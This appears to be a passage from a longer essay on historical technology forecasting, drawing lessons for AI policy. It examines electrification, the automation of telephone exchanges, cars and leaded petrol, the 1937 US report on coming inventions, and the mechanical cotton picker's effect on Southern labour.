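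David's figure of forty years supports the conclusion that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity if firms must rebuild their workplaces to use it. A government may have that long to adapt to the economic effects. Writers on AI now cite the figure more broadly, as a guide to how fast AI may spread, but it is little guide to when other effects will arrive. People needed protection from electric wires thirty years before factories got much benefit from them. In October 1889, when electric light was still a novelty in most of the country, a live wire killed a lineman named John Feeks above a crowded street in Manhattan.

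The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. It was ninety years if counted from 1831, when Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the dynamo. But a factory owner in 1917, when cheap power was newly available, would have seen the productivity surge begin within about five years. A government that waited for clear signs of rapid change would have had much less than forty years to respond.

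More warning would not have made factories electrify much faster either. David notes that at the turn of the century "farsighted engineers" already foresaw how electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. Owners mostly knew that motors worked, but they lacked a good reason to scrap a factory that was still making money.

### The telephone operators

Telephone companies had a long time to prepare for the automation of their exchanges. In the early years, a customer making a call asked an operator, usually a young woman, to connect the lines by hand. In the 1880s inventors developed a mechanical switch to do this, but AT&T, which grew out of Bell's company, did not begin using such switches widely until the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) found in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that automating the exchanges took nearly a century to complete.

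Operators had once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and almost everything else the company did had developed around them. AT&T had to adapt both the switches and its organisation before the two would work together. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the machines improved and the areas they served grew. As in David's account of the factories, a company had to change much of what surrounded the machine before it could profit from the machine.

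*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines how mechanical switching affected young women's employment. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed it in more than half of the US telephone network. Cities were converted at different times, so the paper compares young women's jobs before and after a conversion with jobs in cities that still had manual exchanges. This helps separate the effect of the switches from declines in employment that occurred everywhere, as in the Depression.

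Feigenbaum and Gross also wanted to know what happened to the operators who already had jobs. To find out, they had to identify the same women in successive censuses, which is difficult because women usually changed their surname when they married. They linked the records using family trees compiled by genealogists.

The number of young women working as operators dropped by 50 to 80% after a city converted. Yet later cohorts of young women were no less likely to have a job than earlier ones, because other work grew enough to replace the lost positions. Some of that growth was in clerical jobs that needed similar skills, some in lower-skilled services such as restaurants, and some in new kinds of work.

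The operators who lost their positions did worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than comparable operators elsewhere to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have stopped working. Girls leaving school in a converted city could train as typists instead, but experienced operators had a skill that few other employers wanted and that AT&T needed fewer people to use each year.

The result is some evidence against the worry, raised by the history of the handloom weavers, that too little new work will appear to replace the old. American cities in the 1920s had expanding offices, shops and restaurants that newcomers could go into. Feigenbaum and Gross cannot show that the same would happen if many occupations shrank at once. Operators were a large group for a single occupation, but only about 2% of employed young women. A comparison between cities would also miss any effect felt equally across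 the country.

### The four questions for both technologies

Inventors had the idea of the telephone and the electric motor well before 1876. The Frenchman Charles Bourseul described a telephone in 1854, and experimenters built electric motors in the 1830s.

Forecasts of social consequences were better when forecasters could reason from how the equipment worked. Bell could describe a city's telephone network and engineers could describe an electric factory because they were extending systems they understood. Broader hopes were largely disappointed. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, recalls that early supporters of electric motors saw them as a social achievement that would revive craft shops and small businesses and end centralised industry. Motors did help small workshops, but the surge of the 1920s came largely from big factories that could now arrange their machines more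 efficiently.

People with power to act readily believed a forecast once they could see how to profit from it. Western Union entered the telephone business within about two years of Bell's first patent. British Post Office officials were slower, and turned down Bell's British patent at about the time he was dealing with Western Union. Preece's point about messengers made sense given British wages, but it assumed that people would use a telephone only for errands that a boy could run.

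Public authorities acted late on the dangers and on the monopoly that followed. New York State ordered the wires in its large cities underground in 1884, but the companies stalled, and the city began cutting down dangerous wires in earnest only after Feeks died. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national electrical code in 1897. Fear of a communications monopoly was older than the telephone. Hochfelder counts more than seventy bills between 1866 and 1890 to create a government telegraph service that would compete with Western Union or take it over. Congress did not create such a service. AT&T later bought control of Western Union and agreed to give it up in 1913, while the government was investigating AT&T's hold on the market.

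The government did almost nothing for the operators, although AT&T scheduled each conversion well in advance. The company tried to limit dismissals by leaving vacancies unfilled and hiring temporary staff. Women who lost their jobs anyway could not claim unemployment insurance, because no state had a law providing it until Wisconsin passed one in 1932.

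## The automobile and leaded petrol, 1900 to 2021

Public health officials were among the car's early supporters because they wanted horses out of the cities. New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, each producing about 22 pounds of manure a day. Flies bred in the manure and spread typhoid, and in dry weather it blew about as dust. In American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*, the historian Joel Tarr collects American magazines' predictions about replacing horses with cars. *Scientific American* predicted that public health would benefit "to an almost incalculable degree" and described motor vehicles as nearly silent. In 1908 the writer Harold Bolce estimated that not banning the horse cost New York about $100 million. He reached this figure by blaming horses for 20,000 deaths a year, traffic jams and part of the cost of living.

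The streets did become cleaner. Reformers also hoped the car would end the isolation of farm families. Cars spread quickly in the countryside, from about 31% of American farms in 1920 to 58% in 1930.

### The horse-manure crisis of 1894

According to a popular story, *The Times* of London predicted in 1894 that nine feet of manure would cover every street in the city within fifty years. Four years later, the story continues, delegates to the first international planning conference met in New York, found no solution to the manure problem, and went home after three days instead of ten. In this account, the arrival of the car then eliminated the problem, and the prediction turned out to be false.

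Nobody has documented either event. The story apparently comes from *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an article by the historian Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a libertarian think tank. Davies used the story to argue against planning and the precautionary principle, which he took to mean forbidding any technology until someone proves it harmless. He gave references for his figures on horses but none for the newspaper article or the conference. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) repeated both as fact and added, also without a reference, that a New Yorker had expected manure to reach third-storey windows by 1930.

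*Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on an amateur historian's website, The Attic of Gallimaufry, reports no trace of the panic before 2004. *Horse Manure Fake News* (Jefferson 2024) adds that *The Times* could not find the article either. Jefferson also knows of no evidence for the conference, but it is harder to dismiss because, according to *Crisis of 1894*, contemporaries did mention a planning meeting, though not one that broke up in despair. The design podcast 99% Invisible has removed the crisis from *The Big Crapple*, its history of New York's horses, noting that some details were unsubstantiated.

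The manure problem was real, and Morris describes heaps forty and even sixty feet high on vacant lots in New York. But cities dealt with much of it before cars were common. In the 1890s George Waring reorganised New York's street cleaning, other cities copied him, and electric trams replaced horse-drawn streetcars. Cars did not outnumber horses in New York's traffic counts until 1912. The story is poor evidence about false alarms because nobody has found who raised the alarm.

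### Road deaths

Horses also killed people. Morris counts 200 deaths in New York in 1900 and gives a rate for Chicago in 1916 of 16.9 deaths per 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* puts American motor-vehicle deaths in 1913 at 4,200, or 33 per 10,000 vehicles. This is about twice the Chicago rate for horses, although cars also travelled further. An observer could reasonably have hoped that cars would be safer, because they did not kick or bolt.

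Hardly anyone in 1900 seems to have predicted tens of thousands of road deaths a year. By the 1920s the danger was already visible. In 1923 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wrote that a driver who killed a child and pleaded unavoidable accident was committing "the perjury of a murderer", as quoted in a University of Virginia article on the historian Peter Norton's work. That same year, Cincinnati voted on whether to require a governor, a device that limits speed, on every car in the city. Opponents said the rule would cut the city off from visitors and the device would not work downhill. Voters rejected the proposal by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Cars killed 103 people in the city that year and 201 in 1934.

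Motor clubs took the anger seriously. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends to expect "almost unbearable restrictions" unless they persuaded city people that streets were for vehicles, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. The clubs' campaigns shifted much of the responsibility for accidents to pedestrians and helped popularise the word "jaywalker".

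| Year | US deaths per 100 million miles driven | Main safety response |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 18.65 | Cincinnati voters reject speed governors |
| 1966 | 5.5 | Congress authorises federal safety standards for cars and roads |
| 1984 | about 2.6 | New York passes the first state law requiring seat belts |
| 1997 | 1.7 | By now every state except New Hampshire has such a law |
| 2025 | 1.10 (estimate) | |

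The last figure comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that federal estimates for the first half of 2026 are slightly lower again.

CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* presents the long fall in the US road death rate as a triumph of public health and dates systematic safety work to the 1960s. Richter, Barach and colleagues reply in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes* that most of the drop came before 1966. This is true in absolute terms but misleading, because the rate fell by 69% between 1925 and 1966 and by another 69% between 1966 and 1997, a period ten years shorter. The rate had also been rising for five years when Congress passed safety laws in 1966. The laws therefore probably helped, though better roads and more experienced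 drivers had already lowered the rate a good deal.

The car's safety record also looks better when measured by deaths per mile than by deaths per person. Americans drove so much more that, as PBS notes, a person's yearly risk of dying in traffic was almost the same in 1997 as in 1921.

### Suburbs and smog

In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells forecast the spread of suburbs. He argued that a city's size depends on how far people can travel in about an hour, predicted special roads for motor traffic, and thought a Londoner in 2000 might choose almost any part of southern England as a suburb. He exaggerated the distance, but his forecast was specific and he explained his reasoning. Wells expected people to have more choice about where to live, and said little about the possibility that many of them would be unable to shop or get to work without driving.

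Tarr calls the car's promoters "extremely shortsighted" about air pollution. They were overconfident, but they failed to foresee smog mostly because of what Merton called ignorance. People knew that exhaust could poison someone in a closed garage, but nobody knew that sunlight could turn it into smog until the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked this out in Los Angeles around 1950. In 1970 Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust pollution from new cars.

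### The poisonings of 1924

Leaded petrol is different, because experts warned about it almost immediately. Engines of the time tended to "knock", meaning that part of the fuel ignited on its own instead of burning smoothly. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. Ethanol worked too, but the fuel needed far more of it, and General Motors could not patent it. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923.

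Tetraethyl lead is an oily liquid that passes through the skin and damages the brain. In October 1924, workers making it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died, and about 35 others became seriously ill. More men died at a General Motors plant in Ohio and a DuPont plant in New Jersey. Workers at the DuPont plant called one building the House of Butterflies, after the insects that poisoned men thought they saw. At least 15 men had died by the spring of 1925. New York City and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol.

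These deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill, but not that exhaust would hurt people in the street, who would breathe far less lead and in a different chemical form. A federal Bureau of Mines study, funded by General Motors, exposed animals to exhaust and reported little danger.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust fumes for the builders of the Holland Tunnel in New York, thought the main danger was slow poisoning. In an April 1925 speech to safety engineers, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that it would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised it. In a passage that opens *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, he says that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise lead poisoning in someone who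 had inhaled the metal.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on lead poisoning in factories, worried that exposure to lead from petrol could not be controlled. She argued that even strictly supervised factories had cases of poisoning sooner or later, and that nobody could supervise a highway. She urged chemists to find a substitute for lead.

### The Surgeon General's conference

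Ethyl, the company selling the additive, suspended sales shortly before the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the two sides together on 20 May 1925. An Ethyl executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God" because it would make oil supplies go further. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, argued that nobody should give up something so valuable because of opinions, and that the critics would have to produce facts.

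The conference met for a single day and left the question to a committee of seven scientists and doctors, who had about seven months to study it. Investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, others who did not, and men in dusty lead trades for comparison. They found some extra lead in the garage workers but no clear case of poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, provided that companies handled the additive safely.

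The committee also knew that its evidence was limited, because drivers had been using leaded petrol for less than three years and few cars were burning it. The members warned that chronic disease might appear after longer exposure or wider use, and they wanted Congress to pay for further research. The Public Health Service never carried it out. In 1959, when Ethyl asked for approval to put more lead in petrol, the service expressed regret that the research had not been done but did not object to the increase.

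### Industry research and the burden of proof

Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont funded Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which did most of the American research on lead and health for about four decades. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. He believed that people excreted lead about as fast as they absorbed it and that nobody fell ill below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, a level much higher than that of ordinary Americans.

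Kehoe's scientific-sounding standard required critics to produce a patient whom leaded petrol had made ill. Henderson had already explained why such patients would be hard to find. Under this standard, a lack of evidence counted as reassuring even though hardly anyone outside the industry was looking for evidence.

The research also had weaknesses. The villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels were a poor guide to natural ones. Kehoe mostly studied healthy working men, although children absorb more lead and their brains are still developing. In 1943 two Boston researchers, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that 19 of 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were doing badly at school.

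### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California, challenged Kehoe's view. He had measured traces of lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, and learned how much lead contaminated ordinary laboratories when he had to keep it out of his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, so the levels Kehoe considered normal were typical but not natural. Patterson and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than 200-fold since ancient times, most steeply after 1940.

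Patterson had shown that the contamination was enormous, but not how it affected people. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, studied this in 1979 by measuring lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren who had no history of lead poisoning. He compared 58 children with high levels to 100 with low levels. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests after he adjusted for differences between the families, and teachers rated children with more lead as more distractible. Critics with ties to the industry later accused him of misconduct. Investigators found some errors in his work but no fraud.

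By then the US had begun to remove lead. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits in 1972, arguing that the Clean Air Act allowed it to take precautions without "irrefutable evidence of harm". According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it in public. The agency issued a final rule in 1973. Ethyl sued, and an appeals court upheld the rule in 1976 by five votes to four.

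Smog control also helped to phase out leaded petrol. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins converters, so filling stations had to stock unleaded petrol. Average blood lead in the US fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in petrol lead, which persuaded many doubters that petrol was a major source. The agency cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90% in the mid-1980s, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

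Other countries took longer. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* gives the UN Environment Programme and the World Health Organization much of the credit for ending sales of leaded petrol worldwide. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, though some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### How much harm it did

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. No national survey measured blood lead before 1976, so they inferred earlier levels from petrol use. Paint, pipes and food cans also exposed people to lead. Because poor children tended to have more lead in their blood, researchers can't be sure they have fully separated the effect of lead from that of poverty.

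Global figures are rougher. The UN Environment Programme says that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. This figure comes from a 2011 estimate by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, which extrapolates from research in a few countries and is best read as an order of magnitude. Some economists also credit the phase-out with part of the fall in crime since the 1990s, but published estimates of the effect vary widely.

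### Could officials have known in 1925?

The officials had no evidence of harm at low doses, as their defenders usually point out. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that researchers could not routinely measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s. The workers who died had handled the concentrated additive. Henderson expected illness that a good enough doctor could recognise, not a small loss of intelligence across a whole population. Anyone who knows what Needleman found will tend to overestimate how convincing Henderson was at the time.

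This seems a fair defence of the January 1926 decision to allow sales, but a much weaker one for the decades that followed. The committee had said that its evidence covered too short a period, and the government did not collect more. Byers and Lord needed no new instruments to test children who had recovered from lead poisoning, and others could have done similar work years earlier.

The Collingridge dilemma does not explain the failure either, because critics described the harm while the technology was still easy to change. Collingridge was right that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen the trouble with lead in petrol, but leaded petrol was not yet on sale. In May 1925, two years after it went on the market, sales had stopped and refiners had other ways to reduce knocking, though at a higher cost.

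*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls leaded petrol a classic example of adopting a technology "without heed to its possible consequences". That description fits smog better, because newspapers covered the dispute over lead, cities banned the fuel and the Surgeon General held a public hearing.

### The four questions, for the car and for leaded petrol

| Question | The car | Leaded petrol |
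|---|---|---|
| Did anyone foresee the device? | Yes. Magazines discussed it widely in the 1890s | No. Midgley found the additive by trial and error |
| Did anyone foresee its social consequences? | Partly. People expected clean streets and easier rural travel, and Wells expected suburbs, but few foresaw mass deaths or smog | Yes, in outline. Henderson and Hamilton expected slow, widespread poisoning |
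| Did people with power to act accept the forecast? | By the 1920s they could see the deaths, but most voters and officials did not want to restrict cars | Only in part. Officials investigated the warning, then relied on the industry |
| Did they act in time and to effect? | Late. Federal safety standards followed in 1966 and strict exhaust limits in 1970, and both probably helped | Very late. US limits came fifty years after sales began, and then worked quickly |

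Cumming could not have banned leaded petrol in 1925 even if Henderson had convinced him. The Public Health Service could investigate and advise, but only Congress, the states and the cities could prohibit a fuel. New York City dropped its ban in 1928. Congress did not give a federal agency clear power to control fuel additives on health grounds until 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued its rule on lead in 1973.

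## The 1937 US report on coming inventions and the mechanical cotton picker

In 1937 the American sociologist William Ogburn blamed several of his country's problems on a failure to foresee inventions such as the car. Highways were too narrow, he said, and governments could have planned metropolitan areas better. He had just directed a federal study meant to prevent such mistakes. It named 13 inventions for the government to watch, including the mechanical cotton picker. The picker is an especially good test of foresight because officials described both the machine and the harm it might do about eleven years before manufacturers began producing it commercially.

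### Cultural lag

Ogburn was born in Georgia and taught at the University of Chicago. In *Social Change* (1922) he divided culture into a material part, such as tools and buildings, and an adaptive part, such as laws, customs and governments. He thought material culture grows faster and faster because inventors combine existing things, and each invention gives them more to combine. The adaptive part has to adjust and usually does so late, a delay Ogburn called cultural lag.

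In a standard example, fast-moving machinery injured American factory workers for decades before the states began, in 1911, to pass lasting laws to compensate them. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, lists the causes Ogburn gave for such delays, including habit, respect for tradition and vested interests. Ogburn's remedy was "social invention", meaning new policies and institutions such as social insurance.

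A lag differs from Winner's sleepwalking because a government may know that its laws are out of date and still take years to change them. Godin notes that Ogburn himself recognized that a lag is hard to measure, because adjustment is a matter of degree and many changes are gradual. Another weakness of the concept is that it takes the machine as given and covers only how quickly everyone else will adapt. Winner later made much the same complaint about technology assessment.

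### The 1937 report

The National Resources Committee's *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937) was 388 pages long. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, President Franklin Roosevelt took the report on a weekend cruise and then released it with his blessing. Its contributors included S. Colum Gilfillan, who had worked with Ogburn on the history of invention, the medical sociologist Bernhard Stern, and David Weintraub of the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal employment agency.

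The committee looked for inventions that might affect American life within 10 to 25 years, and chose them for their social importance rather than their ingenuity. It then tried to trace their effects. In Ogburn's scheme, an invention first changes the habits of the people who make and use it, then industries, then institutions such as government and the family, and finally beliefs. He recognised that the invention's influence weakens at each stage, because each change also has other causes.

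To estimate how much warning a government could expect, the committee used 19 inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 and voted the most useful of that period. The average intervals were:

- 176 years from the first idea to a working model or patent
- 24 years from then to the first practical use
- 14 years from then to commercial success
- 12 years from then to important use

The last three intervals add up to 50 years. Ogburn concluded that inventions spread slowly enough "to permit time for study and planning".

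These averages are a poor guide to any particular invention. In 1933 Ogburn and Gilfillan had found that the time from idea to market ranged from two years to several hundred, with a median of 33. All of the 19 inventions were also successes. And by the time an invention attracts a government committee's attention, part of the 50 years has usually passed.

The committee wanted officials to study the 13 inventions immediately, and it proposed a permanent board to watch for new ones. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* (1937), a newspaper article about the report, compared the board to a telescope. The article also described a political side to Ogburn's argument. He had said that foresight would have made it easier to transfer work from small local governments to "a more capable centralized government", which was close to what the Roosevelt administration already wanted. In 1943 Congress abolished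 the planning board that had succeeded the committee, and Congress had no technology assessment office of its own until 1972. Inouye and Süsskind (1977) nevertheless call the report "the first modern technology assessment" in the title of their article on it.

### The 13 inventions and what came of them

Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) reprints the list with "synthetic fiber" as the sixth item. The newspaper article has synthetic rubber instead, which is probably right because the fifth item already includes fibres.

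| Invention to watch | What happened in the US |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Picked about 90% of the crop by the late 1960s |
| Air conditioning | In more than half of homes by 1980 |
| Plastics | Used in almost every industry |
| Photoelectric cell ("electric eye") | Common in factories and automatic doors |
| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Sold widely, but nylon and polyester overtook them |
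| Synthetic rubber | A major industry by 1945 |
| Prefabricated houses | Always a small part of the market |
| Television | In nearly nine out of ten homes by 1960 |
| Facsimile transmission | Common in offices, but only in the 1980s |
| Car trailers | Popular for holidays, and cheap housing for some families |
| Petrol from coal | Never important |
| Autogyros and helicopters | Helicopters do specialised work |
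| Tray agriculture (growing crops in nutrient solution) | A small part of farming |

Six of the 13 clearly became important: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber and television. This is a respectable result, though plastics and photoelectric cells were already in use in 1937.

The committee also made sensible forecasts about the consequences of inventions. It thought that air conditioning might encourage factories to locate in warmer regions. It expected television to put theatres into millions of homes, change schooling and increase the power of propaganda. These forecasts make Winner's remark that people in the 1930s would have laughed at a prediction of seven hours of television a day look weaker. The committee did not predict the seven hours, but it took television seriously, and apparently the president did too.

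Critics have faulted the report for missing nuclear energy and antibiotics. Neither is on its list of 13 inventions that might soon be in wide use, nor are radar, the jet engine or the electronic computer, though contributors may have mentioned them elsewhere in the 388 pages. The committee had little reason to list nuclear energy or antibiotics. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until December 1938, and although Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, nobody had yet made it into a practical drug. Under the pressure of war, both atomic weapons and penicillin were in use by 1945. A committee that starts from inventions close to use will tend to miss those that depend on a new discovery.

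### The Rust brothers and the expected harm

Inventors had been trying to build a cotton picker since the mid-nineteenth century. Picking is hard to mechanise because the bolls on a plant ripen at different times, so a machine has to take the open ones without ruining the rest. John and Mack Rust's machine pushed wet spindles through the plant, and the ripe fibre wrapped around them. The Rusts demonstrated it at Stoneville, Mississippi, on 31 August 1936.

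The demonstration did not settle whether the machine was practical, but it alarmed people. Time's *Picker Problems* quotes one Mississippi manager as saying, "I hope it doesn't work." Oscar Johnston, who managed a 10,000-acre plantation, wanted to keep his 3,000 Black workers. Mack Rust claimed only that his machine was better as a cotton picker than the first Model T had been as a car.

The following week, Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said in a speech at Tuskegee, Alabama, that people should think seriously about the human consequences "if the cotton picker ever comes". According to Time, Wallace had heard from a man familiar with the South that an efficient picker might displace more than half a million tenant families, who farmed a landlord's land for rent or a share of the crop.

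Wallace's own department was already paying landlords to grow less cotton. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) points out that the payments gave them both a reason to keep fewer tenants and cash for machines. In his notes, Myrdal quotes an estimate that a plantation in the Mississippi Delta could manage with 40% fewer families. The estimate was conservative because it assumed that some of the remaining families would stay mainly to hoe and pick cotton by hand.

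The Rusts worried about displacement too. John Rust had picked cotton as a boy and held socialist views. The brothers talked of leasing their machine only to growers who paid a minimum wage, limited working hours and employed no children. They also proposed putting most of their profits into a foundation for people who lost their work. The offer was unusual for inventors who needed money, but it could have protected few people because its conditions would have applied only to Rust machines. International Harvester, a much larger company, was developing its own picker and had made no such promise. The Rusts' machine also did not succeed commercially before the war.

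The 1937 report gave the most complete forecast. Ogburn asked whether the South's surplus labour would "flood the northern and western cities", and whether governments would plan and act in time. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* also reports warnings that the effects on Black people might be catastrophic and that the political system of the Southern states might change greatly. The 1937 report covered the picker in one paragraph, but that August the Works Progress Administration (1937) published a separate study of it.

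### How the machine spread

During the Second World War, cotton growers went from having too many workers to having too few, as people left the fields for the military and the factories. At congressional hearings in 1944 and 1945, the cotton industry was concerned about falling prices and the labour shortage. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) reports that Congress responded in 1946 by doubling funds for agricultural research. Some of this money helped to develop seed, chemicals and ginning equipment that suited the mechanical picker.

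International Harvester asked to build a picker factory in 1943, but the War Production Board refused. The company began commercial production in April 1948. Heinicke and Grove (2008) calculate in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* that machines picked 10% of the American crop by 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later.

| Region | Cost per pound in 1949, machine / hand | Cost per pound in 1964, machine / hand | Average year machines reached 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
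|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 / 13.1 cents | 3.3 / 10.5 cents | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 / 11.8 cents | 5.6 / 7.7 cents | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 / 10.7 cents | 8.0 / 8.5 cents | 1960 | 9 |

The costs are in 1960 dollars. In the dry West, machines could work about four times as many hours a season as in the South, so growers there had good reason to buy them at once. In the Southeast, hand picking was usually cheaper until about 1960.

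Growers in the humid South also needed people to weed the crop in spring and summer. Until chemicals could control the weeds, in the late 1950s, a grower who bought a mechanical picker still had to employ field hands. Some planters also felt obliged to keep their workers, and replaced them with machines only as they left. But Heinicke and Grove conclude that Southern customs did little to slow the picker's adoption once it was in mass production, since the Delta and the Southeast had similar customs but adopted it years apart.

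The committee of 1937 had been right about the direction of change, but the speed of that change still surprised experts after 1948. Grove and Heinicke note that the farm sector's forecasts in the early 1950s greatly underestimated how fast mechanisation would go.

### Did the machine push workers out?

Researchers disagree about whether machines drove pickers out of the fields or better jobs drew them away. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attribute 79% of the fall in hand picking to better wages elsewhere and 21% to cheaper machines. The historian Donald Holley, using a similar method, put the shares at 60% and 40%. Grove and Heinicke reject both estimates and find that falling demand for pickers mattered most.

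Wages and employment affect each other. When pay is high, growers hire fewer pickers, but more people are willing to pick. All three studies therefore estimate the supply of labour and the demand for it together. Better factory wages reduce the supply, which is the number of people willing to pick cotton at a given rate of pay. A cheaper machine reduces the demand, which is the number of pickers growers want at that rate.

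Either change reduces the number of pickers. Pay should rise if workers are leaving for better jobs, because growers have to compete for those who remain, but it should fall if growers are replacing workers with machines. The real rate for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, about twice the 16% fall in the real price of cotton. This suggests that demand for pickers was falling faster than supply, although many people may still have left for better jobs.

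The figure measures pay by weight rather than by the hour. Cotton yields rose by 81% over the same period, and a person can probably pick faster in a heavier crop, so hourly earnings may have fallen less than this rate. But wages outside farming were rising by nearly 2% a year, and a falling rate for picking is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of pickers.

Peterson and Kislev's study covers 1930 to 1964, but manufacturers did not produce pickers commercially until 1948. Peterson and Kislev therefore estimated what machine picking would have cost in the 1930s and 1940s, partly from the price of harvesting wheat. They compared only two causes and divided the combined effect between them, so their 79% is the share of that combined effect due to wages, not the share of the whole decline.

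Grove and Heinicke studied 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and included cotton prices, crop yields and federal programmes that reduced the acreage planted. They also counted what growers spent on recruiting, transporting and housing pickers. In the model they favour, they calculate the effect of machines as follows:

1. The real cost of machine picking fell by about 4.1% a year.
2. Each 1% fall in that cost reduced growers' demand for hand picking by about 1.6%, so demand shrank by 6.6% a year.
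3. Allowing for the response of wages, this reduced the amount of cotton picked by hand by 5.7% a year.
4. The actual decline was 12.3% a year, so machines account for 47% of it.

Other versions of the model give different answers.

| Grove and Heinicke's model | Share explained by cheaper machines | Share explained by better wages elsewhere | Share explained by lower cotton prices |
|---|---|---|---|
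| Supply and demand, with yields affecting both | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Supply and demand, with yields affecting supply only | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Single equation | 56% | −7% | 9% |
| Single equation, allowing for events in particular years | 65% | −4% | 17% |

The second row follows Peterson and Kislev's approach, and its split between machines and wages is nearly the same as theirs. Even in that row, better wages explain only about a quarter of the total fall. The choice of approach depends on whether a heavier crop made growers want more pickers, and it seems reasonable to think that it did.

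Still, the percentages make the estimates look more secure than they are. A negative share would mean that better factory wages kept people in the cotton fields, which makes little sense. Grove and Heinicke explain that states with high factory wages also tended to have high yields, so the model cannot separate the two effects well. Their favoured model also implies that machines alone would have cut pickers' pay by 30% a year, which is hard to believe when pay actually fell by less than 3% a year.

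The fall in pay is better evidence than any of these models, and it supports Grove and Heinicke on the 1950s. Peterson and Kislev may be closer to the truth about the 1940s, when war industries were hiring and hardly any growers had a mechanical picker. The economic historian Gavin Wright had already suggested that better jobs pulled people off the land in the 1940s and lack of work pushed them off in the 1950s.

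### The move to the cities

Ogburn's question goes beyond the labour market for pickers, since a person could lose a job in the fields and stay in the South. The National Archives, in a photograph caption, credits farm machines, including cotton pickers, with much of the migration from countryside to city between 1910 and 1950, when about 3 million Black Southerners moved north and west. Tractors may have contributed a good deal, but cotton pickers cannot have, because growers had only just begun to buy them in 1950.

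More Black Southerners left in the 1950s and 1960s. A study by Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of the 1950s migration to the picker alone. Racial segregation gave Black families a reason to leave even if their jobs were safe, and earlier migrants could help them find work and housing in the North. Ogburn was right to expect a huge movement to the cities, but that movement was well under way before the machine arrived, and the machine was only one of its causes.

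The evidence better supports what he said about Southern politics. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners had opposed federal welfare programmes because they wanted a large, dependent supply of labour. Once they had machines, Alston and Ferrie argue, landowners had less reason to oppose the programmes, and their representatives in Congress relented. The civil rights movement was also transforming the South in these years, so it is hard to say how much of the political change the picker caused.

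### Federal help for growers and workers

The cause of the decline matters for judging the government. Peterson and Kislev observed that if machines pushed people out, the researchers and companies that developed the machines share responsibility for the social harm. Grove and Heinicke's evidence implies that these developers do share responsibility.

The government also reduced demand for pickers, probably without intending to. In 1956 its Soil Bank programme began paying growers to plant grass instead of cotton. By 1958 growers had taken 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29% of the area planted two years earlier. Grove and Heinicke estimate that while the programme operated, hand picking fell about one and a half times as fast as in an average year. They cannot rule out another cause, but they found no obvious one.

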